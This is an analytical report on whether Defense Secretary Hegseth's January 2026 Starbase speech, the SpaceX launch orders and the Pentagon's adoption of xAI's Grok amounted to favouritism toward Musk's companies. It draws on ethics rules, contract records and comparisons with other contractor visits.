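Some critics think it matters little whether anyone broke a rule. In June 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office published *Special Interests Over the Public Interest*, a list of Musk's actions during his time in government. It concedes that not every item was illegal, but argues that conduct which served his interests at the public's expense was scandalous "regardless of whether it subjects him to criminal prosecution". It also alleges that some of his actions may have broken the law.

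Critics can also argue that the appearance of favour is a harm in itself, even if SpaceX and xAI won every contract on merit. People outside the Pentagon cannot watch it choose a supplier, so they judge by what they can see. If a defense secretary praises a major donor from a stage at the donor's own factory, a rival company may decide that a bid is not worth the cost, and other executives may decide they should donate too. An official who has doubts about Grok may keep quiet.

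Warren has also raised similar concerns about a traditional contractor. In June 2026 she wrote a letter seeking an ethics pledge from Erich Hernandez-Baquero, a Raytheon executive whom Trump had nominated to run space acquisition, because she doubted he would be impartial (Novelly, 2026, *Sen. Warren seeks ethics pledge from Raytheon exec*). Her standard is easier to apply to a nominee than to Musk, because a nominee can promise to stay out of his former employer's business.

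The obvious reply is that the critics' argument, taken strictly, would bar officials from dealing openly with any large supplier whose owner is active in politics, whichever party the owner supports. The Pentagon cannot avoid SpaceX, which launches nearly all of its satellites, and a defense secretary has good reasons to see the factory. If Hegseth stayed away for appearances' sake, the Pentagon and SpaceX would still do business, but less of it in public. Such a rule would also penalise Musk for legal donations.

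This is a good defence of the visit but a weaker one of the rest of the evening, because Hegseth could have toured the factory and praised its engineers, then announced Grok at the Pentagon a week later. A reasonable observer is also supposed to know the relevant facts. Someone who knew that Hegseth had visited Lockheed Martin the same day would probably find the SpaceX stop less suspicious than someone who had read only a headline about the launch orders.

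The public has had few facts about xAI's dealings with the Pentagon. When Warren wrote in September 2025, DefenseScoop found no public contracting records for any of the four AI agreements announced that July. The Pentagon could have dispelled much of the suspicion by explaining how it chose the companies, while still making all its factory visits.

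## Whether the visit favoured SpaceX or endorsed its owner's products

Between 5 January and 27 February 2026, Hegseth visited at least 14 sites belonging to 12 companies, two of which build rockets that compete with SpaceX's, so a stop at SpaceX was not in itself a favour. But he chose Starbase for the biggest announcements of the tour, and one of them concerned a product made by another of Musk's companies.

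### The other stops on the tour

WTKR's *'Arsenal of Freedom' tour brings Hegseth to Newport News Shipbuilding* reports that the tour began at Newport News Shipbuilding, which HII owns. The Department of War's *Hegseth Launches Multistate Tour in Support of Defense Industrial Base* (2026) gives the tour's aim as rebuilding the military by engaging with its suppliers. The table lists the company stops in the first phase. Lockheed Martin and Boeing compete with SpaceX through ULA, which they jointly own.

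| Date (2026) | Company | Place | Competes with SpaceX in launch? | Major policy speech or product announcement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | HII | Newport News, Virginia | No | No |
| 8 January | Divergent | California | No | No |
| 9 January | Rocket Lab | Long Beach, California | Yes | No |
| 12 January | Lockheed Martin | Fort Worth, Texas | Through ULA | No |
| 12 January | SpaceX | Starbase, Texas | – | Both: the AI strategy and Grok |
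| 2 February | Blue Origin | Merritt Island, Florida | Yes | Policy speech on space and weapons buying |
| 9 February | Electric Boat (General Dynamics) | Quonset Point, Rhode Island | No | No |
| 9 February | Anduril | Rhode Island | No | No |
| 9 February | Bath Iron Works (General Dynamics) | Bath, Maine | No | No |
| 18 February | Boeing | St. Louis, Missouri | Through ULA | No |
| 23 February | True Anomaly | Denver area, Colorado | No | No |
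| 23 February | Sierra Space | Denver area, Colorado | No | No |
| 27 February | General Dynamics | Camden, Arkansas | No | No |
| 27 February | L3Harris | Camden, Arkansas | No | No |

Hegseth visited Rocket Lab three days before he visited SpaceX. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that Rocket Lab's Electron flies more often than any other American rocket except SpaceX's, and the Long Beach Post (2026) described the two companies as rivals. Hegseth promised "larger, longer, and more predictable contracts to companies like this one", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation (2026). He said this on the day the Space Force announced SpaceX's launch orders, and he was less explicit about future business when he later spoke to SpaceX's workers.

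The Blue Origin stop is the closest match. Jeff Bezos appeared alongside Hegseth, as Musk had, and the compliments were similar. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Sees ‘Plenty of Winning’ for Bezos’ Blue Origin* (2026) quoted Hegseth as saying, "Blue Origin is going to do plenty of winning." He also said the Pentagon did not care "what name is printed on the side of the rocket". In WCBM's *Hegseth taps Blue Origin for U.S. space defense*, Bezos thanks him for having "selected" the company for the tour, which suggests the Pentagon picked the site. SatNews' *The Next Phase of Pentagon Reform* (2026) called the speech "a major policy address", but AZERTAC's *At Blue Origin, Hegseth escalates criticism of legacy defense procurement*, a summary of a SpaceNews report, treats it as a sharper version of an existing message. Bezos also founded Amazon, which sells cloud computing to the Pentagon, but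 the published accounts of the speech mention no Amazon product.

Four months after the praise for Blue Origin, the Space Force had yet to certify the company to bid against SpaceX for the most valuable military launches, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blue Origin Still in Running for Top Satellite Launches, US Says* (2026).

Hegseth's tone varied with the type of company. SpaceNews' *At Colorado space firms, Hegseth casts Pentagon bureaucracy as the enemy* reported that he spoke especially pointedly at commercially minded firms, where he attacked Washington. At Boeing, he told workers that their leaders needed "tough truths", and that he wanted "no more monopolies" and "no more ridiculous CEO salaries", according to the Department of War's *Hegseth Brings DOW's Arsenal of Freedom Tour to 'Fighterland USA'* (2026). He was not critical of every large established contractor, and praised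 L3Harris for having "set the pace". But because he consistently treated SpaceX as one of the newcomers, he gave it no warning about monopolies, although it dominated military launches.

Department of War officials also billed the Starbase speech in advance as a major one, which they did not do for Hegseth's remarks at Lockheed Martin. He spoke for much longer at Starbase, too. The official recording lasts 45 minutes, including Musk's introduction, compared with about 28 minutes at Boeing, 24 at L3Harris, 20 at Sierra Space and under 10 at True Anomaly. At Bath Iron Works he said little even about the new battleships that interested his audience, according to NHPR's *Hegseth's Arsenal of Freedom tour stop at BIW thick on pride* (2026).

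SpaceX therefore got much the same visit as other companies, but also a speech that no other company got. Hegseth said he could think of no more fitting venue. That makes sense for a speech about speed, but less so for the mention of Grok, which has nothing to do with building rockets.

### Earlier announcements at contractors' plants

Presidents of both parties have made similar visits to arms factories. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, George H. W. Bush went to Raytheon's plant in Andover, Massachusetts, and praised the Patriot missile to the people who built it. On 2 September 1992, two months before an election, he told General Dynamics workers in Fort Worth that he would let Taiwan buy up to 150 of their F-16 fighters. Lockheed bought that plant the following year, and Hegseth spoke there on the day of the Starbase speech. In May 2022 Joe Biden visited the Lockheed Martin plant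 in Troy, Alabama, which makes Javelin anti-tank missiles, and urged Congress to approve $33 billion in aid for Ukraine.

Bush's announcement in Fort Worth did more for its host than anything Hegseth said at Starbase, since it cleared the way for a sale worth billions of dollars. That precedent makes it hard to argue that a policy speech at a contractor's site is improper in itself. But the federal rule on endorsements covers defense secretaries and exempts presidents, so the Bush and Biden visits are better evidence of custom than of what the rule allows. It also matters to the critics that Bush and Biden talked about what their hosts' factories made, whereas Hegseth used one Musk company's factory to promote another Musk company's product.

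### The rule on endorsements

Section 2635.702 of title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Title 5*, forbids officials to use their public office to endorse "any product, service, or enterprise" or to benefit themselves, friends, relatives or business associates privately. It also forbids them to use their position in a way that people could reasonably take as government endorsement of someone else's activities. An official can therefore break the rule without making any money. A separate criminal law covers conflicts of interest.

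There are two main exceptions. An official may promote a product if a law gives the agency that job, as when a Commerce Department officer explains the advantages of buying from an American company to a foreign government. An official may also endorse a product by certifying that it meets the agency's standards or giving it an award under an agency programme. In the text's example, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency may confirm in a letter that an oil company's refineries comply with air-quality rules, even knowing that the company uses such letters in its advertising. But an assistant attorney general may not use the title to endorse a crime novel on its cover.

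The Office of Government Ethics, which writes these rules, says in *Endorsing Organizations, Products, or Persons* that officials may not use their positions "to suggest" that any part of the executive branch endorses an organisation or product. But the regulation does not define an endorsement, and its examples are much simpler than a cabinet member's speech about a company that already supplies his department.

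Enforcement is weak. A March 2025 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) explains that the ethics office can ask an agency to investigate and can recommend discipline, up to suspension or removal. The agency's own ethics officials or its inspector general would carry out the investigation. In practice, any serious penalty for a defense secretary would have to come from the president.

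### Applying the rule to the speech

Much of what Hegseth said about Musk was ordinary courtesy to a host. He thanked Musk for the tour and for his "vision", and closed with "God bless this company that you've built". His praise for SpaceX went further. He said "There's nothing like this in the world", according to the Department of War transcript, and described the company's culture as something authoritarian states could not copy. He was giving a favourable opinion of an enterprise in his official capacity, and neither exception obviously covers that.

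Hegseth's defenders could say that he praised SpaceX to explain a policy and did not urge anyone to buy from it. They could also point to his prediction of "plenty of winning" for Blue Origin on the same tour. If calling SpaceX unique broke the rule, that prediction probably did too. The whole tour would break the rule if it were read strictly, so a strict reading is a poor way to show that Hegseth favoured one company.

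The Grok announcement looks easier to defend, because a defense secretary may tell the public which products his department will use. Hegseth did not say how well Grok worked, but he then promised that "the world's leading AI models" would soon be on every network, which implied that Grok was one of them. The agreement with xAI had been public since December, which weakens this defence, because Hegseth added only a launch date and the prestige of the occasion. The certification exception does not help much either, since he did not mention any standard that Grok had met.

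Hegseth thanked Google and Musk in almost the same words. He thanked Google "for leaning forward and making the investment" in Gemini's rollout, then thanked Musk and his "incredible team" for "leaning forward with us on this as well". Google arguably got the more substantial compliment, since it was for work already done. But Hegseth named nobody at Google, while he named Musk ten times in the speech, crediting him with a method of management and deferring to his views on hypersonic weapons and long-range drones ("he's 100 percent correct"). The speech treated the two products similarly but gave Musk more attention than Google, although his presence on the stage accounts for some of the difference.

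Hegseth also wanted AI that was "objectively truthful" and not "woke". He was restating a policy that applied to Google's models as much as to Musk's, since President Trump had signed an order in July 2025 requiring federal agencies to buy language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. Musk advertises Grok in similar terms, so a listener could have taken the remark as a hint about Grok.

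The remark about computing power is the hardest to interpret. Hegseth named SpaceX as a partner alongside four companies with large cloud businesses, but in January Musk's big AI data centres still belonged to xAI. Hegseth may have mixed up the two companies or had plans in mind that he did not describe. The remark is a weak endorsement, because he did not rank the companies or recommend anything. It still deserved a follow-up question, because it could have been a clue to business that SpaceX was discussing with the Pentagon.

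Together, these passages are probably not a breach that an ethics official would punish, but in them Hegseth gives Musk personally more credit than the policy required.

### The two Tesla cases

Two events in March 2025 came much closer to advertising, and both involved Tesla, the car company Musk runs. On 11 March Trump inspected five Teslas outside the White House with Musk, who was then a government employee. Trump said he would buy one to support Musk and called the car he sat in "beautiful" (NHPR, 2025). He held notes on the cars' prices and features.

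Warren and three other Democratic senators asked the ethics office to recommend an investigation of Musk. They accepted that the rule did not bind Trump but argued that it bound Musk as a special government employee. In House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Connolly Sounds the Alarm on Ethics Violations* (2025), Representative Gerald Connolly demanded that the White House account for any staff who had helped with the display.

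Eight days after the display, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Fox News viewers to "buy Tesla" stock and said it would never be this cheap again. The letter from Senator Reed's office (2025) notes that Lutnick gave the interview in his official capacity. According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2025), his former firm, Cantor Fitzgerald, which his children now ran, had held about 740,000 Tesla shares in 2024 and upgraded its rating of the stock on the day of the interview. POGO asked for an investigation of both the display and the interview. The Campaign Legal Center, another watchdog, complained to the ethics office and the Commerce Department. A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Maxine Waters also called for an investigation (Senator Warren's office, *Warren, Waters Call for Investigation After Commerce Secretary Lutnick Promotes Tesla Stock*,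 2025), and Reed wrote to the department's inspector general.

No penalty for Musk or Lutnick appears to be public. In an Associated Press report published by Arab News, ethics experts said Lutnick had broken the rule, while a White House spokesman praised his career and did not say whether anyone would reprimand him. The ethics office refused to comment on either case. Trump had fired its director, and the complaints went to the acting director, Douglas Collins, who was also a member of the cabinet.

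Enforcement had been only a little firmer in Trump's first term. In 2017 his adviser Kellyanne Conway told television viewers to buy Ivanka Trump's products. The ethics office found "strong reason to believe" that she had broken the rule, and it recommended discipline. A White House lawyer went over the rules with her, and she promised to follow them.

Hegseth's speech was milder than all of these. Conway and Lutnick told the public to spend money on something unrelated to their jobs, whereas Hegseth was talking about his own department's suppliers. The White House display was more like the Starbase event, because both put Musk and a senior official in front of Musk's products. In the Associated Press report, the ethics lawyer Kathleen Clark distinguished a president's opinion of a product from an "extravaganza" that turns the White House into a set for advertising. Hegseth's event had some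 elements of an extravaganza, but it took place on SpaceX's own premises and most of the speech was about how the Pentagon is run.

### Complaints and missing records

No ethics complaint or official opinion about the Starbase event appears to be public. Hegseth's critics have filed complaints on other matters. The Steady State's *Complaint and Request for Investigation into Partisan Political Activities* (2026) objected to his speech at a campaign rally in Kentucky. In November 2026, the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) complained in *DOD IG must investigate Hegseth's partisan propaganda video* about a video the Pentagon had made before a House vote on impeaching him. Their apparent silence about Starbase may mean that they thought the case was weak or remembered what happened to the complaints about Tesla.

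The Pentagon's planning records would be the best evidence for or against favouritism. They should show who proposed Starbase, whether officials considered another site for the AI strategy, and when they decided to include Grok in the speech. The critics' case would be stronger if Musk or his staff asked for Grok to be announced there, particularly if officials moved the strategy's launch to suit him. A list of candidate sites drawn up using the same criteria for every stop would support the Pentagon.

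It also matters who paid for the event. If SpaceX paid for the staging, the Pentagon accepted a contractor's help to promote its policy. If the Pentagon paid, taxpayers covered part of an event that also advertised SpaceX. Either arrangement could be harmless if the Pentagon had the same one with Blue Origin and Boeing. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the costs of any stop on the tour.

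## Whether the $739 million launch award was connected to the visit

The Space Force placed more than half of the $739 million in launch orders five weeks before Hegseth spoke at Starbase, and it had probably opened the bidding for all of them by the end of September 2025. The award was therefore unlikely to be a favour connected to the visit. But SpaceX was the only bidder, which is a more serious concern than the date of the announcement.

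### What the Space Force ordered

On 9 January 2026 Space Systems Command, the part of the Space Force that buys its satellites and launches, announced nine launches under three task orders. These are orders for specific work under a contract that SpaceX had held since June 2024. Five launches are for the Space Development Agency (SDA), which is building large networks of military satellites in low orbit. The other four are for the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites.

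| Order | Satellites | Launches | Planned launch dates | Date of order | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDA-2 | 18 for missile tracking (L3Harris) and 8 for fire control (Millennium Space Systems) | 3 | From July–September 2026 | 8 December 2025 | $254.8 million |
| SDA-3 | 18 for missile tracking (Lockheed Martin) | 2 | From April–June 2027 | 8 December 2025 | $163.0 million |
| NTO-5 | Classified NRO satellites, number undisclosed | 4 | October–December 2026 and January–March 2028 | 9 January 2026 | About $321.3 million |

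The order dates and values come from HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal contract records, such as *FA881124DB003-FA881126FB001* (2025) for SDA-2. HigherGov lists the NRO order at $642.7 million, but it appears to have entered the amount twice, because the three orders add up to the announced total when that figure is halved.

The eight fire-control satellites are meant to test whether satellites in low orbit can follow a missile precisely enough to direct an interceptor at it, which is harder than tracking alone (Erwin, 2026, *Space Force awards $739 million in launch orders to SpaceX*).

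The need for the SDA launches goes back to the Biden administration. According to Breaking Defense's *SpaceX to launch next SDA missile tracking satellites*, the agency ordered the tracking satellites in January 2024 and chose Millennium to build the other eight that April. All 44 would have needed a launch provider under any president. SpaceX will launch Lockheed's 18, although it competes with ULA, which Lockheed half owns.

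### How a Lane 1 order is made

All three orders belong to Lane 1 of the Space Force's launch programme, National Security Space Launch Phase 3. In Lane 1 the Space Force accepts a somewhat higher risk of failure in return for lower prices and quicker launches. Lane 2 is for missions that Space Systems Command (2025) calls "no fail", and rockets need much more demanding certification to fly them.

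To bid for Lane 1 launches, a company needs a place on the contract and a rocket that has flown successfully. Seven companies applied for a place in 2024, according to HigherGov, and the Space Force approved SpaceX, ULA and Blue Origin. It added Rocket Lab and Stoke Space in March 2025. Rocket Lab's Electron flies often but is far too small for Lane 1, so the company cannot bid until its larger rocket, Neutron, has flown successfully.

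That left three possible bidders in January 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Sweeps Another Round of Space Force’s More Commercial-Like Launch Orders*. Erwin counted only two, reasoning that ULA's Vulcan was the only certified rocket apart from SpaceX's. But only Lane 2 required certification. Blue Origin's New Glenn had flown successfully twice, which was enough for Lane 1.

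Space Systems Command then asks the approved companies for proposals for a particular set of launches. Sweetspot's *National Security Space Launch (NSSL) Phase 3 Lane 1*, which summarises the Space Force's ordering guide, describes a two-stage assessment. Officials first check that the rocket has flown and that the company has passed an audit of its quality controls. They then compare the companies' technical plans, past performance, use of small businesses and prices. Officials may choose a more expensive bid if it is better. The winner works for a fixed price. The contract records list the command's office in El Segundo, California, as the buyer for all three January orders.

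A company that loses a task order of this size can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. According to HigherGov, each of the three competitions drew only one bid, so there was no losing bidder to protest. A rival that thought the terms favoured SpaceX could have protested before the bid deadline, but only if it was ready to compete.

The records do not show why ULA and Blue Origin did not bid. ULA had a backlog of launches from an earlier phase of the programme, and Blue Origin had only just begun flying New Glenn, so both may have lacked spare rockets. They may also have expected to lose. Single bids also occurred before Trump returned to office. HigherGov lists only one for a $155.2 million Lane 1 order that SpaceX won in October 2024, less than three weeks before the election. A Lane 1 order of June 2025, worth up to $85.0 million, attracted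 two bids, according to HigherGov, and SpaceX won that as well.

The Space Force invited other bids in 2025 but received none, whereas the Air Force had not invited any for the purchase that SpaceX sued over in 2014.

### The timing

The Space Force had been planning more Lane 1 competitions since at least spring 2025, before the three days between the award's announcement and the speech raised suspicion of a favour. In March of that year, the officer in charge of buying launches said Space Systems Command would request proposals "later this spring" and hold more competitions in the following fiscal year.

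The contract records give reference numbers for the requests but not their dates. All three numbers contain the digits 25, for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2025. Other Lane 1 orders follow the same pattern. The request for the October 2024 order has a 2024 number, although SpaceX won the order in fiscal 2025, and the request for an April 2026 order has a 2026 number. So Space Systems Command probably began the January competitions more than three months before the speech.

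If the requests went out in the spring as planned, Musk may still have been in the government, and critics could reasonably ask whether he influenced the terms. That charge would be separate from one based on the visit and would need its own evidence.

Officials could still have timed the announcement to suit the visit. They took a month to announce the two December orders, which was unusual. Space Systems Command announced the October 2024 orders on the date in the contract record, and the April 2026 order one day after its recorded date. The most likely explanation is that officials were waiting for the NRO order, dated 9 January, so that they could announce all three together. Their press release quotes a colonel on speed and value for money but mentions neither Hegseth nor Starbase, so it did little to publicize the visit.

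Evidence that Hegseth's office or Musk had intervened would change this assessment, such as a message asking Space Systems Command to add launches, to write requirements that only SpaceX could meet, or to sign the last order before 12 January. Contract records cannot rule out such intervention, because a phone call would not appear in them. They do show that a call in the days before the visit could have had only a limited effect, because by then only the NRO order remained unsigned and SpaceX was the only bidder.

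### The price

An official who wanted to reward SpaceX could also have let it overcharge. The table compares the January orders with SpaceX's other large Lane 1 orders. The October 2024 figures come from SpaceNews, the April 2026 figures from Space Systems Command, and the July figures from its *Space Force Awards Task Orders to Launch Space Based Sensing and Targeting*.

| Announced | Launches | Total | Average per launch |
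|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 9 | $733.5 million | $81.5 million |
| January 2026 | 9 | $739 million | $82.1 million |
| April 2026 | 2 | $178.5 million | $89.3 million |
| July 2026 | 18 | $1.6 billion | $88.9 million |

The January launches cost less than 1 percent more, on average, than those the Biden administration had ordered 15 months earlier. Prices rose by 8 or 9 percent in the two later batches, both of which came after the visit. The increase may be smaller, however, because HigherGov lists the April order at up to $170.7 million, or about $85.4 million a launch, close to the $84.9 million average for SDA-2.

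The missions are not strictly comparable. They carry different satellites, and the later batches launch from different sites. The April order calls for one launch from Florida and one from California, while all 18 in the July order are to leave from California by the end of 2027. Space Systems Command also sorts Lane 1 missions into four tiers of government oversight, from one that resembles an ordinary commercial launch to one with much closer supervision, which generally costs more. The announcements do not give the missions' tiers, so it is impossible to say how much of the price difference is due to oversight.

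Lane 2 awards give a rough idea of what a rival might have charged. In April 2025 Space Systems Command assigned seven launches to SpaceX for $845.8 million and two to ULA for $427.6 million, or about $121 million and $214 million per launch. That October, according to GovConWire, SpaceX received $714 million for five launches and ULA $428 million for two, or about $143 million and $214 million per launch. ULA may have had the harder missions, so the companies' prices for the same mission would probably be closer than these figures suggest. Even so, it is unlikely that ULA could have beaten $82 million for a Lane 1 launch.

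These figures make it unlikely that the Space Force overpaid SpaceX in January as a favour. But $82 million may still have been a high price, because SpaceX could have asked for more in both October 2024 and January if it expected no competition. Average prices also don't show whether anyone gave SpaceX extra or earlier launches.

### How few rivals can fly

The stronger worry is that the Space Force has almost no alternatives to SpaceX. SpaceX's two main competitors both had problems within five months of the Starbase speech. On 12 February, one of the four solid rocket boosters on ULA's Vulcan malfunctioned during a Space Force launch, according to *ULA's Vulcan Gets USSF Payloads to Orbit Despite Another SRB Anomaly* (2026). The satellites reached orbit, but it was the second such fault in two years. ISS Tracker's *Space Force faces surge in demand for heavy-lift launches* reported that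 Vulcan remained grounded while ULA investigated, which left SpaceX as the only company flying national security missions.

Blue Origin won its first Lane 1 order on 28 May. Hours later, one of its New Glenn rockets exploded and badly damaged its launch pad at Cape Canaveral, Breaking Defense reported in *Extra $11 billion to fund huge leap in Space Force launches* (2026).

In late July, two months after the explosion, the Space Force placed the biggest order so far, giving SpaceX the 18 launches for $1.6 billion, more than twice the value of the January award. Space Systems Command said it had taken an "unprecedented" two months to go from identifying the need to placing the order, including one month for companies to prepare their proposals. Such a short competition suits a company that already has spare rockets.

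The whole process for this award took place after Hegseth's visit, so its dates, unlike those of the January award, do not help rule out a connection. That does not mean the visit caused the award. With Vulcan grounded and New Glenn's pad damaged, the Space Force could hardly have got 18 launches by the end of 2027 from any other company.

SpaceX may also have built some of the satellites. On 29 May the Space Force gave the company a $4.16 billion order to speed up a network for tracking aircraft from space, according to Breaking Defense's *SpaceX wins $1.6B to launch Space Force ‘sensing and targeting’ sats* (2026). The office that manages the network is also buying the 18 launches. Space Systems Command said the launches would carry equipment for communications and for tracking objects in the air, but it refused to name the programmes, citing security. If the network is among them, the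 government is paying SpaceX both to make satellites and to launch them. The Space Force had chosen nine companies, including SpaceX, to compete for the satellite work, so it had more potential bidders than the launches did.

The Space Force has replied that more competition is coming. On 8 July it added Impulse Space and Relativity Space to Lane 1, bringing the number of approved companies to seven. Colonel Eric Zarybnisky, its acting head of launch buying, called this "exactly the kind of result we envisioned" in Space Systems Command's *Space Access Awards 2 Contracts to On-Ramp New Providers*. He said the two companies could compete for many upcoming missions as soon as each had completed one successful launch.

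Nine days later the Space Force raised Lane 1's contract ceiling, the most it may spend on the programme, from $5.6 billion to $17 billion. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the Space Force now expected about 170 missions instead of 60. Its December 2025 notice to potential bidders, reproduced in SAM Daily's *National Security Space Launch (NSSL) Phase 3 Lane 1* (2025), had mentioned only about 30. The programme can run until 2034, so a company that first flies in 2027 or 2028 could still win a good deal of work.

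This is a reasonable plan for the 2030s, but it offers little competition now. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Launch Program Sees Demand Surge from 60 Missions to 170* reported in July that only SpaceX, ULA and Blue Origin had flown a qualifying rocket. It predicted that the other four would do so within a year or two, but new rockets are often late, and raising the ceiling does not make them fly sooner. In the meantime, most of the extra money is likely to go to SpaceX, because Lane 1 guarantees no company a share.

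Lane 2 divides the work in advance. The original plan assigned 28 of 54 missions to SpaceX, 19 to ULA and seven to Blue Origin, so the Space Force was prepared to pay higher prices to keep a second and third supplier in business. But a company benefits from this arrangement only if it can fly its missions. In October 2026 the Space Force moved six national security launches to SpaceX because ULA's Vulcan rocket was still grounded, according to SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026).

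## How xAI was chosen for Pentagon networks

In 2026 the Pentagon had almost no alternative to SpaceX for launching its satellites, but it could choose among several American makers of advanced AI models. It gave xAI the same contract ceiling as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and Grok reached GenAI.mil no sooner than ChatGPT did, so xAI is unlikely to have had a faster route onto the site than OpenAI, its closest rival. It is less clear why the Pentagon included xAI at all. It gave no reason in its announcements for choosing xAI in particular, and a former official described the company as a late addition.

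### The agreements of summer 2025

On 16 June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for combat and administration. The next day a CDAO official said that partnerships with other "frontier" companies, the makers of the most advanced models, would follow "in the coming weeks", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*. On 14 July the office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google and xAI.

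The Pentagon had committed very little of this money. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) pointed out that the full $800 million was not guaranteed. OpenAI's contract record on HigherGov shows that the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 at the start, about 1 percent of the ceiling. By the end of March 2026, it had extended the contract by a year and raised the recorded value by one dollar. HigherGov also lists a July 2025 award to AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company, on nearly identical terms. This may be one of the three July agreements under another name, but the record doesn't mention xAI.

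If xAI's agreement followed the same pattern, it was worth about $2 million at first, a trivial sum for Musk, but it could lead to much more. OpenAI told DefenseScoop that its project was designed to lead to a possible production agreement, and xAI could now present itself as a military supplier. AFP's *Elon Musk's xAI inks Pentagon deal for contentious Grok chatbot* (2025) reported that xAI launched a "Grok for Government" business on the day of the award and said that every federal agency could buy its products.

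OpenAI's contract was an "other transaction agreement", which frees the Pentagon from most of its usual buying rules. HigherGov lists it as "competed" through an open call for proposals, but gives the number of bidders as "not applicable". In the July announcement, CDAO (2025) said it had used its own buying authority for the awards, and that this proved the Pentagon could buy as fast as technology changed. Doug Matty, who then ran the office, presented the awards as part of a plan to rely on commercial products. In the announcement, the office did not say who else applied, how officials compared the proposals or whether they turned anyone down.

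xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each got a contract with the same ceiling, so choosing xAI did not take a place from the other three. If any other company lost out, the Pentagon has not named it.

### The "late addition"

Eight days after the July announcement, NBC News reported that, according to a former defence employee, nobody had considered xAI for such a contract before March 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office later quoted the report's description of xAI as a "late-in-the-game addition under the Trump administration".

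A former employee could know which companies colleagues were discussing before the employee left, but would know only second-hand what happened afterwards. March may be the last point at which the source had direct knowledge, rather than when something changed. The account is therefore decent evidence that xAI was not part of the original plan, but much weaker evidence of why the Pentagon added it.

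One possible reason is that Musk was leading DOGE that spring, and an official might have wanted to please him or might have had a request from his staff. But xAI was also a young company. AFP dates Grok's launch to the end of 2023, so it had been on the market for little more than a year when the early discussions took place. An office that wanted every leading American model could have reached xAI last for that reason alone.

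The June statement to DefenseScoop fits either explanation. It shows that the AI office was already planning several more partnerships a month before the July awards, but the official named no companies. xAI received its award no later than Google or Anthropic, so if officials added the company late, they did so before the three July agreements were ready.

xAI's track record was indeed short, as Warren pointed out on the strength of NBC's report, but the Pentagon was deliberately looking beyond its usual suppliers. OpenAI, too, launched its "for Government" business only when it received its award, although it was far better known than xAI and its ChatGPT had started the boom in such products. A short track record is a reason to ask why the Pentagon chose xAI. It does not make the choice improper.

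### From agreement to launch

When GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, the Department of War called Google's Gemini the first of several models. Officials said then that Anthropic's Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. So the Pentagon was planning to add Grok before it signed the agreement with xAI on 22 December, and it wanted models from all four companies it had picked that summer.

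The Department of War did not name the official who approved the December agreement or mention a competition. It advertised "real-time global insights" from Musk's social network X, a feature no rival could easily match, and said they would give staff "a decisive information advantage". Posts on X can help analysts follow a fast-moving event, though many are false. The Pentagon did not mention X when it announced Grok's launch in August, so it is unclear whether staff got this feature.

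xAI signed its GenAI.mil agreement about seven weeks before OpenAI, whose deal the Pentagon announced in February in the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. The two companies nevertheless started on the same day.

| Company | First agreement ($200 million ceiling) | Agreement to join GenAI.mil | Available on GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | July 2025 | By December 2025 | 9 December 2025 |
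| xAI | July 2025 | 22 December 2025 | 31 August 2026 |
| OpenAI | June 2025 | February 2026 | 31 August 2026 |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | None announced | Not by 31 August 2026 |

The December announcement set a target of "early 2026" for Grok, which Hegseth narrowed to January at Starbase. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Grok was still only a plan in late April, and it was no further along in June. ChatGPT was also late. *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reports that in mid-June the Pentagon expected it within weeks.

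None of the announcements explains the delays. Both products arrived together, so the cause may have been on the Pentagon's side, perhaps in approving them for sensitive data. xAI may also have had its own problems, including a change of owner in February. Grok took about eight months from agreement to launch, and ChatGPT took less than seven. If a senior official was trying to move Grok ahead of its rivals, the effort failed. xAI did get early publicity, because Hegseth announced Grok on stage long before anyone could use it in the department.

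The Pentagon has not published a figure for Grok's use. About 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil, without Grok or ChatGPT, by the day Grok arrived. More than two million used it in a single week in September, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). Grok and ChatGPT may account for some of the increase, but use was already growing quickly. Emil Michael told an audience that the number of AI users across the department had risen from 80,000 in December to 1.5 million by June (DefenseScoop, 2026).

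In the AI strategy, Hegseth told the AI office to measure how much staff use AI systems and what difference the systems make, and to base future funding mainly on the results. Separate figures for each model should therefore exist. If few people chose Grok but the Pentagon kept paying for it, critics would have a better argument than any based on the launch.

The Department of War suggests that staff use Grok for managing supply chains and for "market research analysis for acquisition professionals". The second use is awkward because acquisition staff decide what the Pentagon buys and from whom, and they may be researching SpaceX, which now owns Grok. There is no evidence that Grok's answers favour SpaceX, but the Pentagon has reason to check.

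It is also unclear how Grok handles the data staff enter. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI's military version keeps what staff type inside its own environment and does not use it to train models. The Pentagon's announcement about Grok does not give the same assurance. But both products have passed the same security level, so the difference may be only in how the announcements were written.

### Classified systems

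On 23 February 2026, Axios reported a deal to use Grok in classified systems. Warren cited it in her letter three weeks later. The Deep Dive's *Elon Musk’s xAI Wins Classified Pentagon Access* described the deal as clearance for the military's most sensitive networks and said the administration had never publicly addressed the overlap between Musk's White House role and his ownership of xAI.

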